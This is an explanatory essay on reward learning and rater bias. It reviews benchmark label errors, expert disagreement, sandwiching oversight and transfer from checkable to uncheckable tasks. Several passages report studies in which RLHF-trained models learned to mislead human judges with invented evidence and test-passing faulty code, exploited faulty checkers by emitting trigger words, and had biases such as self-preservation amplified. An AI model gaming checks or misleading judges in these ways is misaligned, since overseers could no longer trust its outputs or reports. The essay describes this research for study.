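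OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second look at the benchmark, covering the 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required specific implementation details. For example, one problem's tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

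A strong model had struggled with these problems, so the rate for the whole benchmark should be lower. But even if all the others were sound, about 82 of the 500 problems would be flawed, or 16%. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the benchmark independently, mentions an earlier estimate of 5 to 10% on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts, which were public and had probably been in the training data. A model that has memorized the name `get_annotation` can pass where an equally capable model fails. This error favours models trained on more of the material, and averaging over problems doesn't remove it. OpenAI stopped reporting scores in February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same.

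The tests can also be too lenient. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review changes that the automatic grader had passed (*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026). The maintainers would have turned down many of them. Some of these rejections may be about quality rather than correctness, since a maintainer can refuse a working change that is hard to read. But if the target is code that people would use, the test results overstate success.

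### How often experts are wrong

The SWE-bench audit is also evidence against gold labels, because three experts had reviewed every problem. Gupta and Joshi report errors in other reference sets, affecting 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of human judgements on individual steps of mathematical solutions. In a sample of database questions, 62% had annotation errors.

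Experts often fail to reproduce one another's answers to hard questions. For *GPQA*, Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) had specialists write difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and had other specialists in the same fields answer them. The second group was right 65% of the time, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they recognised afterwards.

Agreement is no better when people compare outputs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that its trained labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, about the same rate as researchers on an earlier summarisation project.

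What such a figure says about error depends on whether people make the same mistakes. Suppose every comparison has a correct answer, and each labeller gets it wrong with probability e, independently of the others. Two labellers disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

```
disagreement = 2e(1 − e)
```

A disagreement rate of 27% implies that e is about 16%, and a majority vote of three would be wrong about 7% of the time. Neither figure includes mistakes that all the labellers share. AI judges seem to share many errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier models together provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

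Errors of this size can greatly distort a developer's estimate of rater bias. In the earlier example, experts approved 280 of 400 answers and ordinary raters approved 328, a gap of 12 points. If 40 of the expert labels are wrong and the mistakes fall equally in both directions, they cancel out and the estimate is still correct. If all 40 are wrong approvals, the raters are too generous by 22 points, and if all 40 are wrong rejections, by only 2. The developer therefore needs to know which way the experts err, and collecting more labels from the same experts won't reveal that.

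Gold labels do worst on independence, because haste, shared training or a preference for fluent writing can mislead both experts and ordinary raters. The labels are more independent when experts run the code or look up the citations, because what they find doesn't depend on how an answer reads.

### When people want different things

In the cases so far, a correct answer existed, even if experts missed it. Now suppose a parent asks whether to give a 12-year-old a phone. Two experts agree on the facts but recommend different answers because one puts more weight on safety and the other on independence.

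Sceptics of anchors reply that no gold label exists in such a case. As with the two raters who disagreed about a poem, calling either expert biased means taking a side, and averaging their judgements may produce a compromise nobody wants.

Defenders can reply that the developer has asked the wrong question. "Which answer is better?" may have no correct answer, but "Does this answer report the evidence accurately?" has one, and so, at least in principle, does "Which answer would this parent choose after a week of thought?" Many of the biases that worry developers are also mistakes by anyone's standards. For example, neither the cautious parent nor the relaxed one wants an invented statistic.

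The second reply seems right about errors that all sides would reject, and those may make up a good part of the problem. But it doesn't settle which target to use. Suppose 60% of informed parents would choose the phone, and 80% of a panel of raters prefer the answer that recommends it. If the target is the majority view, the panel is right. If the target is the share of parents who hold each view, the panel is off by 20 points. If the target is what this particular parent wants, the panel's figure is barely relevant. The bias in the same ratings could therefore be zero, large or unknown, depending on which target the developer chooses, and measurement can't settle that choice.

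A reliable judge doesn't help if the criteria it applies are wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a system whose trainers scored medical answers against written criteria. A strong judge avoided the growing errors that a weaker one made in applying them. But judges who compared the answers without the criteria preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

### When the system changes the judgement

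A forecast can influence the correction a centre applies to balloon measurements, as RAOBCORE shows, but it can't change the air the balloon passes through. Reward learning lacks this protection, because training rewards a system for writing text that its judges like.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects the mistakes people make when judging a model's answers. The team used questions about long passages and programming problems, both with known correct answers, so that they could tell when a judge was mistaken. People had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was right, and the team compared their mistakes on answers from before and after training.

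Training made the systems more convincing without making them better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on the passages and 18.3 points on the programs. Although nobody had trained the systems to deceive, they had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that still passed the tests people thought to try.

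This undermines any correction that a developer calculates once and keeps using. If half the answers about the passages are wrong both before and after training, a 24-point rise in the share of wrong answers that are accepted raises overall approval by 12 points, even though the answers haven't improved. A bias estimate made before training includes none of that increase. Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant followed the same pattern.

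The judges in 2024 were people in a hurry and the models were small, so the exact figures are weak evidence of how an expert would judge a current system. Later work has mostly used AI judges, and some of it gives less reason to trust careful judgement. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, systems trained against judges that reason before deciding learned to produce answers that also fooled the separate "gold" judge used to measure the truth. The systems reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark. During training with the weaker judge of medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65%.

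### A bias that every rater can miss

Wen and colleagues' judges made mistakes, but *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that training can strengthen an unwanted habit even if every comparison is correct.

The researchers first fine-tuned a model so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", it gave either a good answer that mentioned "AI", often irrelevantly, or a poor one that didn't. GPT-4.1, standing in for human raters, then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst formed a training pair. In 41% of the pairs only the best answer mentioned AI, and in 0.1% only the worst did. When people did the labelling, the figures were 36% and 1.3%.

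The raters did not like the word "AI". Given two answers with similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without it 79.4% of the time. But a comparison records only which answer won, not why, so the reward model learned to reward the word along with quality, and it scored the version containing the word higher in 76.9% of matched pairs. After this training, practically all of the model's answers mentioned AI, up from 19% before.

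The same method, with the system choosing the highest-scoring of up to 16 answers, amplified nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of Nike and a drive for self-preservation. Outside reward models with no preference for the word didn't prevent the effect either, because the good answers still contained the word. Three reward models designed to resist such problems either let the effect spread to every answer or limited it but produced much smaller gains in quality.

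Gold labels on the same pairs would have been accurate anchors, but they would not have exposed this bias. The answers that mentioned AI really were better, so an expert would have agreed with the ordinary raters, and the difference between the gold labels and the raters' labels would have been close to zero. Matched pairs that differ only in the word "AI" do reveal the bias, but a developer has to suspect that word before building them.

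Hahm and colleagues created the link between quality and habit on purpose, and they leave open whether it arises in ordinary training. A weaker link still raised the share of biased answers from 11% to 33%, but without a link the share did not rise. Some natural links seem likely, since a company's most capable model might also have the strongest house style, but nobody has shown that they are strong enough to matter.

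### Which checks a system learns to exploit

Fatigue and flattery don't affect automatic checks, but training can still exploit their errors. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the damage depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the system being trained can find an error and repeat it.

Two experiments in their review show the contrast. In one, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, and the trained model still scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. In the other, the checker accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The model learned to write the word, and its true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. This checker might have done very well in an audit before training, when few answers contained the word.

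Model judges have natural faults of this kind. One judge accepted answers that introduced a line of reasoning but didn't give it, and during training 94% of the system's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

Zhang's leaky programming tests didn't lead to this. The share of reward that went to wrong programs stayed level for 400 training steps in the main experiment, and it didn't grow in a longer run either. Final performance on new tasks was only 0.2 points lower than with the stricter tests. The wrong programs were varied and the untrained models already produced them, so there was no single trick to learn. Zhang's models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and a far more capable system might find tricks that these could not.

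### Which candidates are most exposed

A candidate is safest when the system's output never reaches the source of the judgement. The pharmacists' purchases come close to meeting this condition, because no AI system was involved when they chose their headache remedies. Resolved events are nearly as safe, except where a forecast influences what people do, as a widely read prediction of a bank run might. Hindsight feedback is less exposed to the system's influence than an immediate rating, as long as customers see the consequences or the simulation does not depend on the assistant's claims.

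Verifiable rewards differ in how easily a system can exploit them. A proof checker leaves little to exploit if a person wrote the statement to be proved. A test suite leaves more, particularly if the system can edit the tests, and a model judge leaves the most.

Training could make clicks on Twitter's "See less often" button a biased measure of dissatisfaction. The earlier example assumed that 10% of dissatisfied users click it. A system trained to improve the resulting estimate could learn to send notifications that people dislike but don't bother to dismiss. If the share of dissatisfied users doubled from 20% to 40% while their click rate fell from 10% to 5%, 2% of all users would click in both cases, and the estimate wouldn't change.

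Training can bias gold labels whenever the expert has to read the system's own account of its work. The same risk applies to Everitt and colleagues' safe states if a person does the judging there. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some gold labels out of training and using them only to measure, and by collecting new ones as the system changes, much as VarBC updates its coefficients in every cycle. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a checker's errors on the system's own outputs at the start and end of training.

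Using a trustworthy source during training helps only partly. In the experiments with planted faults, researchers replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. When they did this on every tenth step, the milder faults only delayed learning. Preventing a collapse required the perfect checker on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

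## Whether an anchor on checkable tasks corrects bias on tasks that cannot be checked

Answer keys and proof checkers are among the most accurate candidate anchors, but no program can confirm that an essay or advice is good. Supporters of anchors hope to measure rater bias on checkable tasks and subtract it from ratings of the others. Sceptics doubt that the bias is the same on both kinds of task.

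A trusted signal on one kind of task improves the bias estimate on another only if the same rater bias affects both and the reward model links the two. Francis and colleagues found a similar requirement for balloons and satellites that observe different air.

### When the correction helps and when it does harm

The raters choose the more confident of two correct mathematics solutions 73% of the time, which implies a bias of 1 in log-odds towards confidence. Suppose the same raters compare a confident answer and a tentative one, both written to someone who is thinking of leaving a secure job. The confident answer really is slightly better, by 0.5 on the same scale. The table shows the result when a developer subtracts the bias of 1 learned from mathematics.

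| Bias towards confidence in advice | Confident answer's lead in the ratings | Lead after the correction | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 2 |

If the bias is the same in both tasks, the correction recovers the true lead exactly. The bias on the uncheckable task might be only 0.2, perhaps because people distrust anyone who is too sure about a stranger's life. In that case the raters had the order right, and the correction reverses it. The bias might instead be 3, perhaps because raters who can't check the advice judge it mostly by its tone. The correction then helps but leaves two-thirds of the error.

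In general, the correction reduces the error if the bias in arithmetic has the same sign as the bias in advice and is less than twice as large. An anchor placed where the bias is smallest therefore doesn't make the scores worse, and its main harm is that the developer comes to believe the problem is solved.

The link between the tasks can be explicit. A developer could fit the ratings with a separate term for tone:

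```
log-odds = r(A) − r(B) + c × (tone(A) − tone(B))
```

If c is the same for every task, the arithmetic pairs determine it, and the ratings of advice then determine r. If advice has its own c, the arithmetic pairs don't constrain it, and the developer again knows only the sum of reward and bias. A compromise would allow the two values to differ but penalise large differences. Someone would have to choose how strong the penalty is, because the difference between the two values can't be estimated from the ratings.

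Most reward models have no such term, and training on arithmetic may or may not change how they score advice. If the training data include biased ratings of advice, a flexible reward model can fit all the data by ignoring tone in arithmetic and rewarding it in advice.

A single value of c is a strong assumption. Metz and colleagues point out that feedback depends on the task and on the rater's background, and that current methods often fail to model either.

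### Training on mathematics, testing on conversation

*Where and What to Reward* (2026) tests how much training on one kind of task improves performance on another. Yin, Fu and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, many times with the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts per run, changing only the type of prompt and the source of the reward. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from many subjects with known answers, or open-ended chat. The reward came either from a verifier that checked the final answer or from a reward model that was not given the known answer.

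The table gives results on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and on AlpacaEval 2. In AlpacaEval 2, an AI judge compares a model's answers to open-ended requests with another system's answers, and the score adjusts for length.

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Many subjects, verifier | 77.6% | 35.1% |
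| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6% | 47.8% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

Skill carried over in both directions between mathematics and chat. Training on mathematics alone raised the chat score from 4.3% to 29.9%, and training on chat improved mathematics performance almost as much as training on mathematics did. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may have learned something about correctness from human preferences. If so, reward models link the two kinds of task to some extent.

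However, the gain in chat from training with verifiers soon levels off. Another model, trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts, scored only 30.3%. The gap was similar in an 8-billion-parameter version of the experiment, where the model scored 35.6% after training on mathematics and 63.6% after training on chat. Some of the early gain may also come from learning to give an orderly reply rather than from better judgement, since the starting model had not been trained to answer requests.

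The remaining gap is harder to explain. It may reflect real qualities that a verifier doesn't measure. But the reward model was trained on human preferences, and the AI judge probably favors similar answers, so both may reward the same features that don't make an answer better. Yin and colleagues controlled for length and formatting on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, and the chat-trained model still led the mathematics-trained one by 77.0% to 62.8%. Tone and flattery, among other things, could still contribute to the gap.

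Yin and colleagues made a comparison that comes close to adding an anchor. They trained one model on half mathematics and half chat, with the reward model scoring everything, and then trained another with a verifier scoring the mathematics half. The verifier raised MATH500 from 78.6% to 81.0% but did not improve the chat scores. AlpacaEval fell from 54.0% to 46.5%, and Arena-Hard hardly changed. If the judge shares the raters' bias, though, the lower AlpacaEval score could mean that the model became less biased, and the experiment doesn't show whether it did.

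*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) also describes trouble combining the two kinds of reward, in a model for Indian languages. The developers trained an AI judge for open-ended tasks and optimised their model against it. The model began to wrap short answers in full sentences, and on tasks that called for English, the share of answers in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%. Mixing in automatically checked prompts, including at a ratio of 70 judged to 30 checked, did not work. The developers had not compared the judge with human preferences in these languages, so it is unclear how much the judge contributed to the trouble.

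### From easy problems to hard ones

Whether a task can be checked is often a matter of degree. Most raters could check a school algebra exercise, but few could check a research proof. If a reward model trained on problems that people can judge reliably also scores answers to harder problems well, developers need fewer labels for those.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, using competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5. They trained a reward model to check the steps of solutions at levels 1 to 3, then used it to train another model on problems at all levels, without providing the answers to levels 4 and 5. That model solved 34.0% of the test problems, slightly more than the 33.0% solved by the best earlier system, which had trained on every level.

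Most of the improvement was on the easy problems. During this stage of training, the share of easy problems the model solved rose from 44.1% to 53.8%, and the share of hard ones rose from 14.9% to 16.0%. With a different training set, the easy score rose by 17 points and the hard score by less than 3.

The reward model was more useful for choosing among many attempts at the same problem, where its advantage was larger on the hard problems. The same held to some extent in programming. When a reward model trained on introductory exercises chose among 16 attempts, average accuracy rose from 14.5% with a single attempt to 25.8% on interview-level problems, and from 4.4% to 10.0% on competition-level problems. A model trained on all levels reached 11.3% on the competition-level problems. Sun and colleagues conclude that the ability to judge solutions carries over to harder problems better than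 the ability to produce them, which is encouraging for anchors because a reward model only has to judge.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) reports an even more optimistic result. Training on easy questions recovered 70 to 100% of the benefit of training on hard ones. For example, if a model answers 50% of hard questions correctly without training and 70% after training on hard examples, training on easy examples would bring it to between 64% and 70%. The benefit may shrink when the gap in difficulty is large.

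Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) dispute both results in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They estimated each question's difficulty from the past results of thousands of language models, using a formula much like Bradley–Terry that compares a model's ability with a question's difficulty. They then divided each of six datasets into ten levels and trained seven models on one level at a time. The models improved most on neighbouring levels. The gain shrank as the gap between training and test difficulty widened, and in some cases the trained model did worse than the untrained one. On one broad exam dataset, a model trained on the easiest tenth did well on slightly harder questions, but its performance fell quickly in the harder half.

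Part of the disagreement is about what counts as hard. Kordi and colleagues found that school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps often had little to do with what language models find difficult. A set of questions that people consider hard may therefore include many that are easy for a model, which would make transfer look better than it is. But a developer who needs an anchor cares mainly about what people find hard to check. If a model finds some of those tasks easy, transfer may be easier too. Kordi and colleagues also trained models to answer questions, not to judge answers, so their results don't refute the finding that judging transfers better.

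Studies of reinforcement learning are divided as well. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that models trained on easier problems failed on harder ones, while models trained on the hardest also solved the easy ones. In *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026), a small model trained on Rubik's Cubes scrambled with up to three turns could also solve some scrambled with four or five. But each extra turn adds more of the same kind of work, while moving from arithmetic to career advice changes the kind of work.

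All these tasks have correct answers, and Sun and colleagues explicitly assume that the labels on the easy problems are good. Their experiments therefore test whether knowledge of correctness extends to harder problems. An anchor also requires the raters' bias to extend predictably from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones, which depends on how people judge.

### Non-experts supervised, experts graded

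In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, proposed "sandwiching", an experiment to show how supervisors perform beyond their own knowledge. Researchers choose a task on which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts, hence the name. The ordinary people supervise the model without expert help, and the experts then grade the result. The experts' grades are gold labels for the hard task, and the researchers withhold them until the end.

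Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version, using known answers instead of experts and not training the model further. Participants answered either specialised exam questions or questions about a 5,000-word story that they had five minutes to read. They could talk to an AI assistant that often made mistakes. There were five participants per task and 100 questions, and the researchers excluded one person from each group who did too well alone to count as a non-expert. With the assistant's help, the rest scored about 10 points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they had unaided.

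This looked like evidence that people can supervise a system that knows more than they do. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found a simpler explanation for part of the result. Many participants could have succeeded by giving their own answer when they knew it and trusting the assistant when they didn't. On the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to be right, though people may also talk longer about questions they find hard.

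As a rough calculation, suppose a person knows 40% of the answers and accepts the assistant's answer on the rest, and the assistant is right 75% of the time on every kind of question. The person will be right on 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 85% of the questions, ten percentage points more than the assistant, without finding any flaw in its reasoning.

The same person would also mislead a developer who was checking for a bias toward accepting the assistant's mistakes. If the developer used the questions the person knows as an anchor, they would measure this bias as zero, even though the person accepts every mistake on the other questions.

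In their first study, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people questions that required specialist knowledge, along with a version of GPT-4 that answered 75% of them correctly. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In the second study, participants checked long answers by searching the web and afterwards became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. People's errors in these studies depended on what they already believed about the model, so a bias estimate from easy questions could miss them.

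*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026), a more recent sandwiching study, uses an open-ended task in which users with no technical training describe a website they want. The system breaks the description into small choices, and users can also answer "don't know" or "don't care". The score is the share of the user's requirements that the final specification meets. Compared with free conversation, the method raised this score from 0.359 to 0.554 with one model, but only from 0.565 to 0.618 with another.

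Most of these users were simulated by a language model, and another model did most of the grading. Zhou and colleagues also wrote down in advance what the user wanted in each of the 37 test cases, based on a real website. This made an open-ended task checkable, but it removed the difficulty of not having a list of what a good answer should contain.

The design has had little effect on practice so far. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such oversight methods in production.

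### A general sense of correctness, or an anchor in the wrong place

The optimistic view is that capable models can already tell good work from bad across many subjects, and that training on checkable tasks teaches them to use this ability. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) relies on a similar assumption in looking for ways to get good behaviour from models where people can't reliably supervise them. The transfer between mathematics and chat supports this view, as does the success of reward models on problems harder than those they were trained on.

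A model that can tell good advice from popular advice still has to learn which one its developers want. The checked mathematics fits both "give the correct answer" and "give the correct answer in mathematics and the popular one elsewhere", but only the second rule also fits the biased ratings of advice. To teach the model the first rule, developers would have to give those ratings less weight, and would then have less information about what people value in advice.

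On the pessimistic reading, the anchor covers the tasks where bias is smallest. A confident tone is unlikely to mislead people about a sum, because they can redo it, but it may sway them a great deal on a question about a stranger's career, which they can't rerun. The deferring participant in the calculation above is an extreme case of this.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) provide some support for this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which describes a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. In the first results from their open-ended evaluations, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by frontier agents. If progress on checkable tasks also improved general judgement, the gap should be shrinking.

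Experimental History's *Infinite midwit* takes the idea much further, claiming that skill at problems with verifiable solutions has "nothing to do with" skill at vague ones such as how to live well. Yin and colleagues found that training on either kind of task improved performance on the other, which is evidence against such a complete separation, at least for the open-ended requests in chat benchmarks.

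The rejected papers are also weak evidence about reward models. Writing a paper takes planning and persistence as well as taste, and a model might recognise a bad paper without being able to write a good one, so a gap in performance could grow even if the ability to judge carried over well. None of the experiments above measured a rater bias on checkable tasks, subtracted it from ratings on other tasks and compared the result with trustworthy labels.

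### Gold labels from the hard tasks themselves

A developer could test whether the correction carries over to a given kind of task, such as giving advice, by drawing real requests at random and having people judge the answers with as much time and expertise as they need. The developer would then compare these gold labels with ordinary ratings, both raw and corrected with the bias learned from arithmetic. If the corrected ratings are closer to the gold labels than the raw ratings are, the correction carries over. The sample has to be random for the same reason as in prediction-powered inference.

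The number of gold labels needed is manageable. In the earlier example, experts and ordinary raters disagreed on 16% of answers, and the ordinary raters were 12 points too generous. At that rate of disagreement, about 220 gold labels would measure the gap to within 5 points, and about 1,400 to within 2 points. Each kind of task needs its own sample because the aim is to find out whether the bias differs between them.

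If three experts each spend two hours on a label, at $100 an hour, the label costs $600. A sample of 220 labels then costs $132,000, and samples for ten kinds of task cost about $1.3 million. A large developer could afford this, though it would have to repeat the labeling as the system changed.

Some hard questions need more knowledge than any one expert has. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) offers a way to use experts who can only rule answers out. A heart specialist, for example, may be sure that a patient's heart is not the problem without knowing what is. Suppose each case has four possible answers, and each label rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. A system's wrong answers will then match the ruled-out one about a third of the time, so a system that gives the ruled-out answer in 10% of all cases is wrong in about 30%. For the same precision,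 this estimate needs nearly four times as many labels as one based on full answers, so it saves money only if ruling out an answer costs less than about a quarter as much as giving a full one.

Tasks that no expert can judge are a bigger obstacle than the price of expert labels. Suppose experts can assess 70% of the sample and find that ordinary raters' approval rate on it is 12 points too high. If the raters approved 80% of the remaining answers, the share that deserved approval could be anything from 0 to 100%, so their overall approval rate could be anywhere from 2 to 32 points too high. Labelling more of the tasks that experts can judge would barely narrow that range. Research on transfer has the same limit, as *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* acknowledges, because researchers can test transfer only on questions that people have already labelled reliably.
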